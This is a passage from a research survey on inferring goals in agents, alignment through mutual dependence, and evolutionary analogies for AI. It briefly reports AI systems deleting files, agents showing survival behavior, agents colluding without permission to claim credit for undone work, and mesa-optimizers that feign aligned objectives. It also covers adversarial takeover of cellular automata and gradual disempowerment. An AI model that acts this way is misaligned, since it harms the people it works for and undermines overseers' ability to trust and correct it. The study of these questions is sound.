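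The machine never receives the reward, which exists only in the observer's description. In Biehl and Virgo's worked example, the machine's state is a single number between 0 and 1, and it takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. The number changes just as a probability should under Bayes' rule, and the cutoff comes from the known solution to a standard decision problem. The machine contains the number and the cutoff, but nothing in it represents a reward.

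The definition is too strict for the systems that worry alignment researchers, because it requires exact Bayesian reasoning and the best possible action every time. No language model comes close to either. But the definition clearly shows one difficulty in telling what a system wants. The observer supplies both the beliefs and the goal, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

Suppose the brightest light in the warehouse moves and the robot takes the parcels to it. The robot may want to be near light, or it may want to deliver parcels to the loading bay and wrongly believe that the bay is wherever the light is. Its owners need to know which, because a map would help a robot that was mistaken about the bay but would be ignored by one that wanted light. If the robot can read a map, giving it one is therefore a good test.

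More tests of this kind can rule out more readings, but they can't reduce them to one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far more than any real tester will know. In their framework, a goal is an event the system tries to bring about at least once, and the observer may attribute to the system any beliefs about its surroundings. They show that for every deterministic system, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its actual behavior the only optimal behavior. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), develops the mathematics.

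Any system's behavior can be interpreted as pursuing a goal if we assume the system believes that it must do exactly what it does and that any other action would permanently ruin its chances of success. McGregor and colleagues describe this result as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", because it undermines the hope that agents can be identified by some distinctive behavior.

The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the belief that always works explains nothing. To state it, the observer has to write out the system's entire behavior. "It wants to win at chess" is useful because it is short and lets an observer predict thousands of moves. McGregor and colleagues agree that some readings are better than others, but their theory can't yet rank them. They suspect that a ranking will have to account for systems' limited memory and computing power.

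Their framework also shows how an observer can misread even a well-behaved agent. Suppose a robot has to succeed once, and after its first move there is a 90 percent chance that it has already succeeded and is in room X. Otherwise, it has failed and is in room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Pressing button A succeeds in X, and pressing button B succeeds in Y. The robot should always press B, because it has nothing left to gain in X. An observer who didn't know that only the first success counts would conclude that the robot thought it was in Y, even though the robot could be 90 percent sure it was in X.

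### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby published a paper claiming that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but their proof did not establish this. If the claim were true, anything that competently controls its surroundings would have to contain a model of them, which researchers could look for. But alife has produced many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a different version of the theorem that covers such robots.

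An observer can interpret a thermostat as having beliefs and a goal. Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the temperature reaches 23 degrees and on when it falls to 21, so the room cycles through 21, 22, 23, 22 and back to 21. The observer can read the thermostat's "on" state as the belief that the room is at 21 or 22 degrees, and its "off" state as the belief that it is at 22 or 23. After every new measurement, the thermostat is in a state whose belief is true. If the observer also attributes to it the goal of keeping the room between 19 and 25 degrees, then under this interpretation the thermostat always believes that it is meeting its goal.

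Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can do the same for any deterministic system that, from some starting point, keeps itself and its surroundings within an acceptable range forever. The range can apply to the surroundings, as with the thermostat, or to the system itself, as with an animal that regulates its body temperature. In both cases, the observer attributes beliefs about the surroundings.

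The theorem covers so much because it allows trivial models. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, yet it counts as a good regulator of an open door. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme, because the detective's beliefs depend on each new clue. Virgo and colleagues think the difference is how closely a system is intertwined with its surroundings, but they do not yet have a measure of this.

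The thermostat's goal is just as open to interpretation as the counting machine's beliefs. A range of 19 to 25 degrees fits its behavior, but so does 21 to 23, or anything below 40. The observer even chooses which part is the agent, because the definition of regulation treats the thermostat and the room almost symmetrically. Whether an AI system "has a model" or "is an agent" is therefore a poor test of danger, since a doorstop can pass it. It would be better to ask how much the beliefs attributed to the system change with what it encounters.

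### How alignment researchers look for beliefs and goals

Alignment researchers usually start with more information about a system than an alife theorist assumes. Behavior depends on beliefs and goals, so someone who knows two of the three can try to work out the third. As *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out, planning derives behavior from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning, an established machine learning technique, infers a goal from behavior and a world model. The paper proves that an agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that researchers who know the agent's behavior and goals can extract that model.

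In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed looking for selection theorems, which are results about what any process that selects for good performance, such as evolution or training, will tend to produce. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves several that apply to agents that perform well only on average and sometimes act at random.

Nayebi's method infers what a system knows from how it bets. Suppose a robot's grip succeeds 70 percent of the time, and the robot must bet on whether more than k of its next 100 attempts will succeed. A robot that bets well says yes for every k up to 69 and no from 70 on. The point where it switches shows that it estimates its grip's success rate at about 70 percent, even if no engineer can find that number inside it. The method also works when the robot bets imperfectly. If the better bet wins 90 percent of the time, and the robot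 wins 5 percent less often than the best possible bettor, it chooses the worse bet only about 6 percent of the time.

Nayebi proves that an agent needs this kind of knowledge to perform well, along with a memory of whatever it can't currently see, but only as far as the tasks test for them. Bets on a single attempt do not require an accurate model. More importantly for alignment, the tasks specify what counts as success, so the theorems show what a capable agent must know, but not what it will do with that knowledge when nobody has set it a task.

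Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict it either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants as many good outcomes as possible. It knows exactly how both work in its current patients: treatment A helps 40 percent and treatment B helps 60 percent. The hospital then gives it patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two theories of the disease fit everything seen so far:

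| Theory | Helped by A, with the new drug | Helped by B, with the new drug |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 40% |

An AI will choose B if it holds the first theory and A if it holds the second, and nothing in its past behavior shows which one it holds. Bellot and colleagues also work out when past behavior rules out some decisions, which would be valuable if those were the unsafe ones. Their result helps explain why passing a safety test in one setting can be such weak evidence of safety in another.

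### Systems that would act differently

One way around some of these problems is to change the world and see whether the system adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

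Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on an icy row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30 percent of the time. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should switch sides. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the opposite way. Given enough experiments like these, their procedure identifies which parts of a system are decisions and what those decisions are for.

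The definition oddly implies that a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but is one together with its designers. If someone replaced its heater with a cooler, the thermostat would carry on as before and freeze the room, whereas its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, most networks trained by reinforcement learning are not agents once training stops, but the training process is. This is quite useful for alignment because it directs attention to what the training process was selecting for. The definition fits language models less neatly, since they can often adapt to new information in the middle of a task without retraining.

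Kenton and colleagues used the method to question an earlier safety argument. Systems that recommend content may push users toward extreme views, because extreme users click more predictably. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier proposed, with other colleagues, rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user. They argued that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues showed that this depends on how developers build the model. If they use data on past users' behavior, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model and therefore what the system recommends, so the system would still be adapting to its influence on people.

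The procedure does not trivially attribute goals to every system, since a rock fails the test whatever beliefs an observer attributes to it. But researchers must choose the relevant variables beforehand and be able to intervene on them. This is easy for a mouse on three squares but hard for a language model, whose goal might concern something nobody thought to vary.

### Measuring goal-directedness

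Some researchers try to measure how strongly a system pursues a given goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model does on a task with how well it could have done by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model did no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 at building a tall tower from them if it does as well as its poor measurements allow. The measure distinguishes a lack of effort from a lack of ability, but it covers only goals that the researchers have set. If a model scores low because it was pursuing a different goal, which a low score could mean, the measure can't identify that goal.

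*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it navigated small mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67 percent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key.

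The model may have had something like a desire for keys, or it may have believed that keys are usually useful. To investigate such differences, Arghal and colleagues used probes, small programs trained to recover information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model believed it and the goal were, along with some of its planned moves, and its actions broadly fitted that map. When such a model takes a wrong turn, researchers can therefore check whether its map was wrong, which they could not learn from its behavior alone. However, the researchers had already stated the goal in this case, and it would be much harder to find one that nobody has thought of.

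In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese has no better strategy than wandering, so it behaves the same as a mouse that doesn't want cheese. A mouse that heads straight for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. When two mice compete, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

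They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's numerical settings which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence against looking for goals inside AI systems, because the networks just sorted points into groups, which is hardly having a goal. Arghal and colleagues also got useful results by probing a network's activity while it worked instead of its fixed settings.

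Rajcic and Søgaard's conceptual objections are stronger, and they match the alife theorists' proof that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a particular model of an agent fits a system. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching systems in realistic simulations rather than trying to name their goals. But Ofria's organisms behaved differently in a test environment, and some language models now seem to recognize tests. This approach is safest when the system can't tell that it is in a simulation, which is becoming harder to arrange.

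### Goals that need a living body

Researchers in the enactive tradition think that an observer's choices cannot give a system goals. The tradition grew partly out of the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the word autopoiesis for the way a living cell keeps producing the parts that keep producing it. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde gave an influential definition of agency along these lines in 2009, with three requirements:

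- individuality: the system's own activity sets it apart from its surroundings;
- asymmetry: the system itself regulates how it interacts with those surroundings;
- normativity: things can go well or badly for the system itself.

A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets all three conditions. Its body is precarious, meaning it falls apart unless the bacterium keeps rebuilding it, so sugar is good for the bacterium whether or not anyone is watching. A room at 40 degrees is bad for the people in it but makes no difference to the thermostat. Defining what is good for a system by what keeps it in existence would remove much of the freedom that Virgo and colleagues give the observer. They themselves suggest that the acceptable range could be all the states in which a system still exists.

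In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that ChatGPT has no autonomous agency. They call it a "library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks but has no purposes of its own. They still think it is more than just another tool, because a person and a language model working together can form intentions in a way that no earlier technology allowed.

If this is right, language models have no goals in the full sense, but that would not make them any safer. The GenProg program that deleted the answer files did so without having a stake in anything. The agent that deleted another team's file to free up storage did the same damage whether it wanted the space or only behaved as though it did. Alignment researchers mostly use "goal" to mean whatever best predicts what a system will do in new situations, and a system can be predictably harmful without a precarious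 body.

The most plausible safety benefit is that a system with nothing to lose has no reason of its own to resist being switched off. But staying on is useful for finishing almost any task, so a system that competently pursues someone else's goals could still resist for that reason. Some language-model agents have shown survival behavior in experiments.

The enactive account is more useful as advice about what not to build. If real goals come from having to keep oneself going, developers should be wary of an AI system that must earn the money for its own computing or repair its own hardware. Such a system would also be closer to the ecosystem scenario, in which the systems that keep themselves going are the ones that spread.

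The account is much less helpful for working out which goals a system has. Humans are precarious in the way the account requires, yet they use birth control and sometimes die for a cause. We can't infer what else a creature cares about from the fact that it must maintain itself.

### Goals in tissues and sorting algorithms

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, takes almost the opposite view. He attributes goals to cells, tissues and even simple machines, and treats having goals as a matter of degree. He considers a system to have a goal if it works to reach some state and returns to it after a disturbance. When a flatworm is cut into pieces, each piece regrows what it is missing and stops when the worm is complete. His group briefly altered the electrical signaling in flatworm fragments, which then grew two heads. Pieces later cut from those worms could also grow two heads, although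 their genes had not changed. Levin interprets this as changing the tissue's goal and leaving its cells to work out how to reach it.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that biologists have explained regeneration in flatworms through its mechanisms, without attributing intentions. Levin could accept those mechanisms and still maintain that describing goals helps researchers decide what to change. This position is close to Dennett's, and it makes the dispute partly experimental.

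In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024), Levin, Taining Zhang and Adam Goldstein looked for goals in sorting algorithms, the standard procedures for putting a list in order, because these are simple enough to inspect completely. They treated a list of numbers as a row of cells that have to arrange themselves into a body. Normally one program moves all the numbers, and every move works. In the study, each number followed the sorting rule on its own, and some were faulty and could not move as instructed.

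These self-sorting lists handled faults better than the ordinary programs did. Sometimes a list became less orderly for a while before it improved, which the researchers compared to delayed gratification, as when an animal walks away from food to get around a barrier. The researchers also mixed numbers that followed one rule with numbers that followed another. During sorting, numbers with the same rule tended to gather, although neither rule included an instruction to do so.

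A temporary loss of order is weak evidence that the numbers are getting around a barrier, because a rule that only compares neighbors can cause one by itself. In the list 3, 4, 1, 2, two neighboring pairs are in the right order, 3 and 4, and 1 and 2. The rule correctly swaps 4 and 1, which gives 3, 1, 4, 2, with only one pair in order. A few more swaps of the same kind sort the whole list. The dips also grew under some of the rules as the researchers added faulty numbers, which is better evidence, though a number that can't move may simply force the others into longer routes. The clustering may have a similarly simple cause, such as numbers under one rule moving faster than those under the other.

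The study shows that a few lines of familiar code can have effects nobody noticed for decades, so developers may not understand a system just because they wrote it. It gives much less support to the idea that the lists have goals beyond sorting. McGregor and colleagues' theorem guarantees that an observer can find some goal in any deterministic system, so finding one in a sorting algorithm is unsurprising.

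Levin's flatworm experiments suggest a more demanding test. Changing one electrical pattern in the worms changed what their tissue built, and the change persisted through later injuries. If AI developers could predictably redirect a model across many unrelated tasks by changing one thing inside it, without having to correct each task separately, they would have good reason to call that thing a goal.

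## Alignment through mutual dependence

Levin's account of goals in cells and tissues has also led some researchers to hope that AI systems and people could come to share interests, much as the cells of an animal did. Those cells descend from cells that lived alone, yet they now build and maintain a body without central direction. These researchers doubt that control alone will keep working once AI systems are more capable than the people supervising them.

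### Care and organic alignment

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) argues that care drives intelligence. It defines care as a concern with relieving stress, and stress as the gap between how things are and how they ought to be for some being. A bacterium closes such gaps only for itself and its immediate surroundings, whereas a person can work for strangers or people not yet born. A being that cares about more has more problems to solve, so it has to become more intelligent. The paper suggests building AI around a commitment modeled on that of the bodhisattva, who in Buddhism vows to work for the benefit of all sentient beings.

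Wide concern may well require intelligence, but a system can be intelligent without caring about others. The paperclip machine pursues a planet-wide goal without regard for anyone's stress. Engineers would also have to turn the vow into something that training can reward. If they rewarded low measured stress, for example, a system could score well by sedating everyone.

The company Softmax is trying to turn shared interests into an engineering program. Softmax's *Who we are* names Emmett Shear and David Bloomin as founders. Shear ran the streaming service Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. Adam Goldstein, who worked on the sorting study with Levin, also co-founded the company and now sits on its board.

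Softmax's *Align to flourish* defines organic alignment as what happens when individuals who depend on one another adopt the flourishing of their whole group as a shared goal. Liver cells and muscle cells, for example, do different work but both serve the body. Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. Hierarchical alignment fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and this becomes more likely as the system gets smarter, so control would be least reliable for the systems that most need it.

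Mistaken orders are a problem, but an AI system that overrides them has to be right about which orders are mistaken, and people can correct a deferential system more easily than one that trusts its own judgment. The appeal to nature is also weaker than it looks, because evolution cannot make a plan and impose it from above. Its record therefore provides little evidence about how well such plans would work.

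Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that complete control of a generally intelligent agent is impossible even in principle. For example, a robot waiter needs autonomy and creativity to cope with the unexpected, and these abilities would also let it deceive or disobey. Minai thinks the best anyone can achieve is behavior that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone. The argument rules out guarantees, but a good deal of control is still possible, since an agent that can disobey may do so very rarely.

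Softmax plans to start with small groups of agents that learn together in simple simulated worlds. If a group becomes well aligned, it will count as one larger agent and train alongside other such groups. Softmax wants to repeat this until the agents can align with humans.

*The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a suite of games that Softmax built to measure progress. The benchmark draws teams at random from a pool of agents to find agents whose teams do better than others. In the first game, agents gather resources and defend a colony together, and they can communicate only through their movements and a few symbols. The benchmark began by measuring how well AI agents cooperate with one another, with human participants planned for later.

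*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay for Softmax, explains why the company thinks current training neglects cooperation. It discusses an online poll in which everyone privately presses one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Red is always safe for the person pressing it, but the group's outcome depends on everyone's choices. If 51 out of 100 people press blue, nobody dies, but if only 49 do, those 49 die.

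Agarwal found that AI models often chose blue when they answered quickly and red when they reasoned at length, though small changes in wording altered their answers. He suspects that training on mathematics and programming teaches models to find the best individual move while treating everyone else's behavior as fixed. He proposes rewarding them for sustaining cooperation among other agents that are also learning. The poll is weak evidence for this because everyone also survives if everyone presses red.

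Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* describes a platform, running by late 2026, where people and their coding agents compete in multiplayer games. In one game in Softmax's catalogue, language-model agents bargain and elect a consul who taxes everyone, and the richest player wins. Such a game rewards shrewd bargaining at least as much as concern for the group. Softmax's *Essays and research* lists two essays on alignment from October 2026 but no experimental results. The company has not yet shown that agents trained to cooperate in games also stay aligned with people.

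### How collectives limit conflict

Agarwal concedes that multicellular life and human societies have also produced cancer, arms races and slavery. Cooperation in nature has always been threatened by parts that do better by exploiting the whole. A cell that ignores the signal to stop dividing gains in the short run, but the resulting tumor can kill the animal. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how evolution has nevertheless built new individuals out of old ones. Genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell, cells formed animals, and insects formed colonies.

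An equation by the American scientist George Price separates the two sides of this conflict. Suppose a population consists of equal-sized groups of cooperators and cheats, and offspring always resemble their parents. Let z be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a cheat, and let w be the number of offspring an individual leaves. Z is a group's share of cooperators, and W is the average number of offspring per member of the group. Then

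w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)].

The left side is the average number of offspring multiplied by the change in the overall share of cooperators. The first term on the right, the covariance of W and Z, is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster. The second term is the average of the same kind of covariance within each group, and it is negative when cheats outbreed the cooperators in their group.

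Suppose there are two groups of 100, with 80 cooperators in group A and 20 in group B, and the rest are cheats. Each member leaves one offspring plus five times its group's share of cooperators, but cooperating reduces a member's offspring by one. In group A, cooperators therefore leave 1 + 4 − 1 = 4 offspring each and cheats leave 5. In group B, cooperators leave 1 and cheats leave 2.

| Group | Cooperators and their offspring | Cheats and their offspring | Share of cooperators |
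|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 → 320 | 20 → 100 | 80% → 76% |
| B | 20 → 20 | 80 → 160 | 20% → 11% |
| Both | 100 → 340 | 100 → 260 | 50% → 57% |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups but rises overall, because group A grows so much faster. Group A's share of cooperators is 0.3 above average and its members leave 1.2 more offspring than average, while group B is below average by the same amounts. The term for selection between groups is therefore 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. Inside each group, cooperators leave one fewer offspring than cheats, so the term for selection within groups is −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16. Dividing the sum, 0.20, by the average of three offspring gives a rise of 6.7 percentage points in the overall share of cooperators.

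If the benefit multiplier is two instead of five, the between-group term shrinks to 0.09 and the share of cooperators falls to about 45 percent. With these groups, cooperation spreads only if the multiplier is more than about 2.8 times the cost. Even then, the gain is temporary if the groups never break up and re-form, because cheats keep gaining within each group.

Animals shift this balance toward cooperation by growing from a single cell. All the cells of a new animal are then nearly identical, so cooperators and cheats mostly end up in different bodies. If group A in the example had only cooperators and group B only cheats, there would be no selection within groups, and cooperation would spread whenever the multiplier exceeded the cost. If both groups were half cooperators, there would be no selection between groups, and cooperation would decline however large the benefit.

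Shared reproduction also removes opportunities to cheat. Genes on one chromosome are copied together, so one gene cannot easily gain an advantage by copying itself faster than its neighbors. Mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, usually come from only one parent. Rainey warns that inheriting them from both parents would create harmful conflicts and leave no way to stop damaging mutations from spreading.

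Policing reduces the benefit of cheating. Honeybee workers, for instance, eat eggs laid by other workers, so a worker gains little by laying eggs. In the example with a multiplier of two, suppose the groups punish cheats, so that each cheat leaves 0.9 fewer offspring. The share of cooperators then rises from 50 to about 65 percent instead of falling to 45. This calculation ignores the effort that policing takes.

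Rainey reports an experiment that set these two levels of selection against each other. His colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which look yellow together. The strains differed only in fluorescent color, but the green strain grew faster. Every 48 hours, they chose 30 of the 60 communities and started two new ones from each, using samples of about 100 cells. When they chose communities at random, green had taken over every one after 35 rounds, but when they chose the yellowest, yellow communities survived.

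Selection between groups can therefore hold back a faster-growing part, but here it worked because people kept discarding the communities they didn't want. Rainey expects that bacteria under such selection would eventually evolve interactions that keep the mixture stable by themselves, as they do in mathematical models. Until then, the cooperation depends on outside control, which makes it an awkward precedent for replacing control with shared interests.

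### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (PNAS, 2025), Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg ask whether people and AI could go through such a transition. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) summarizes the early signs they see. AI systems already influence whom people meet and which jobs they get, people and AI shape each other through feedback, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. In a future partnership, humans might provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information.

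Rainey's 2023 paper describes how natural selection could bring the interests of humans and AI closer together. Suppose the law required every child to receive an AI device carrying algorithms that the parents' devices had learned from them. Families would differ in how well people and devices worked together, and children would inherit the combination without the AI needing to enter human genes. Some combinations would leave more descendants, so selection could act on the person and device as a unit.

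The Price equation shows why mutual dependence is a poor route to alignment in the near future. Selection between human-AI pairs works only if the pairs differ, but a few companies supply the same models to millions of people and can update them all at once. Selection among human families also takes generations of about 25 years each, whereas developers replace models within months. Any pressure on models to serve a family would therefore act far more slowly than the pressure to win customers or score well in training.

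*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) also considers AI systems that never reproduce but change the conditions under which people evolve, and AI lineages that reproduce independently and form partnerships with humans. These lineages could develop interests of their own, so the partnerships would need policing, sanctions or a way to choose better partners. A warning about evolvable AI therefore applies to these lineages as much as to any other AI that reproduces.

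Rainey's most plausible near-term example is the company. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't normally have offspring that inherit their ways of working. If a company encoded its routines, training and decisions in an AI system, it could copy that system into new offices and recruit people to work with it. Competition might then favor the combinations of business and AI that copy themselves most reliably. Selection among such companies could be much faster than selection among families, but Rainey expects them to choose and keep people for how well they comply with the AI.

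Even a successful merger with AI might not leave people in charge. When two microbes formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus that controls it, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes and independence. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they created AI. Hochberg is less worried, because many transitions that involved a loss of autonomy also produced more complex and stable forms of life. This reasonably describes what happened to the whole, but alignment is supposed to protect people, who would be the parts.

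Others hope the comparison will lead to better questions about AI safety. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that met on September 17 and 18, 2026, to discuss symbiogenesis, the merging of organisms into new forms of life. Two of its four organizers work at Google, which paid for part of the meeting. James Evans, another organizer, calls the idea a promising alternative to treating AI as either a tool or a ruler. The group plans a position paper and research on combined human and machine intelligence, but it has not yet offered a test of whether this way of thinking about AI makes AI safer.

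### Collectives that outsiders can divert

A collective without a central controller may look hard to take over because it has no single point of failure. Alife researchers have tested this in neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all run the same small neural network. Each cell reads only its neighbors' states to update its own, yet together the cells can grow a picture or agree on an answer.

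*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on an automaton whose cells form the shape of a handwritten digit. The cells exchange signals until they all output the same label for the digit. The researchers left the original network unchanged and trained a second one to make all the cells output "eight", whatever the digit was. During training, about 10 percent of the cells ran the second network. It needed about 2,000 training steps, roughly a hundredth as many as the original automaton.

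Afterward, far fewer hostile cells were often enough, sometimes just 1 percent. A digit covers slightly more than 100 cells, so one or two could mislead all the others. The honest cells adopted the false answer and passed it on to their neighbors because they were good at cooperating. The same openness to signals had earlier let them agree on the right answer.

Some results were more encouraging. When Randazzo and colleagues removed the hostile cells, most digits went back to the correct answer. Hostile cells were also less effective against an automaton that grows a green lizard and had learned to repair damage. The researchers tried to make the lizard lose its tail or turn red, and had more success when they altered the internal state of every cell at once. A collective trained to return to one form seems harder to divert than one trained to agree on any of ten answers.

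*Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata* (Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues, 2022) went further by letting the injected cells follow their own rule and spread. These cells could take over the whole organism and change what it did. Some hostile cells had a rule close to that of the original cells, which suggests that a takeover does not require obviously foreign cells. In another experiment, injected cells helped an organism by stopping it from deteriorating as it aged.

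These experiments favored the attackers, who could learn, while the honest cells could not learn and had nothing like an immune system. A fairer test of organic alignment would let both sides learn and give the honest cells ways to detect and isolate intruders. But anyone who deploys a fixed model faces much the same imbalance, because attackers can keep practicing against it.

Real bodies have immune systems, but some cells still get past them. Rainey's 2026 paper describes cancers that spread from one animal to another in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. Each began as part of a body and became a separate lineage that lives as a parasite on other animals. Hundreds of millions of years of selection for cooperation have made such escapes rare but not eliminated them.

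AI agents can also cooperate well with each other at people's expense. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinating without permission when they were meant to work separately. Much of their joint effort went into getting credit for work they had not properly done. A benchmark that rewards good teammates could rate such agents highly, so it matters a lot whether the team includes people.

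### When AI no longer needs people

The main objection to relying on mutual dependence is that it may become one-sided. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

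People can lose this leverage when AI takes over their work. A strike stops all production in a factory where people do all the work, but at most 5 percent if AI does the other 95 percent, and the owners may then replace the strikers instead of negotiating. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and often treat them worse. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people who lose power in one area to lose it in others. For example, workers who have lost their economic power have less influence over the politicians who could protect them.

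Meanwhile, people are becoming more dependent on AI. If only one side can leave a partnership, the other has little protection. Mitochondria are better off in one respect, because complex cells still need them for energy, but this has not given them much control.

The best reply is that dependence may be needed to create care but not to sustain it. People look after aging parents who can no longer do anything for them. If AI systems came to care about people while still depending on them, that care might also outlast the dependence. This fits Softmax's aim of getting agents to adopt the group's flourishing as their own goal, since an agent with that goal would not drop people as soon as they stopped being useful.

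*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how such a disposition could form and fade. Copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and only copies that make the rewarded choice reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and the rule in the rest, and no copy knows in advance which it will be. If every copy always pursues the task, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule.

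The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of copies pursue the task and 20 percent follow the rule. If p is the share pursuing the task, long-run growth depends on 0.8 × ln(p) + 0.2 × ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.8. This should hardly reassure the people around the lineage, since most copies break the rule even in generations when the environment rewards following it. Brennan and colleagues accept that a fixed prohibition can be better when a single violation would be disastrous, although a mistaken prohibition can also do harm.

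Their model also lets an agent learn from past rewards, which they call socialization when people supply the rewards. Suppose people rewarded an agent for following the rule in 80 of its first 100 episodes, so it now follows the rule about 80 percent of the time. If developers then train it in an environment that rewards only finishing tasks, it will follow the rule only 50 percent of the time after 60 more episodes. If it had first been through 1,000 episodes in the same proportions, the same drop would take 600. But if the agent remembers only its latest 100 episodes, the drop takes about 38, however long people spent socializing it.

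In this model, care can outlast the conditions that produced it, but not indefinitely if later training rewards something else. Similarly, the inherited evaluations of Ackley and Littman's agents decayed once selection stopped maintaining them. Frequent retraining could therefore make an AI system's care less reliable than children's affection for their parents. Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas only on small neural networks, so nobody knows how quickly a large model would change.

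People could keep rewarding good conduct and preserve some of AI's dependence on them, for example by requiring human approval before anyone builds new data centers or gives AI systems more resources. People would have to establish these measures while they still had the bargaining power to insist on them. The measures would also be forms of control, much like the policing that keeps worker bees from laying eggs.

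## Whether results from evolving programs apply to trained neural networks

Most of the evidence so far comes from programs that copied themselves, or from candidates that an algorithm copied, mutated and scored. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. This method calculates how a small change in each of the network's numerical settings, or weights, would affect its errors, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Skeptics think this difference makes most of alife's findings a poor guide to modern AI. They have mostly argued about human evolution, which alignment researchers often use as an example, but their objections apply to simulated evolution too.

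### The analogy with human evolution

Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet few people try to have as many children as they can. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a related worry about AI. A learning algorithm, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer, searches for a network that scores well. If that network also searches, for example by comparing possible plans, they call it a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the one the developers chose. *Mesa-Optimization*, by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, describes humans as the mesa-optimizers of natural selection.

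In the most dangerous case, a capable network with the wrong objective learns to behave as if it had the right one. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that no existing AI system contained a dangerous mesa-optimizer, and that researchers understood very little about when training would produce one.

People use the human example to support two claims. The stronger claim is that AI systems will not pursue what training rewards, because humans do not pursue what evolution rewarded. A single case cannot support that, and Ecoffet and colleagues thought the human departure had turned out well. The weaker claim, which one case is enough to establish, is that selecting for something does not guarantee a creature that wants it.

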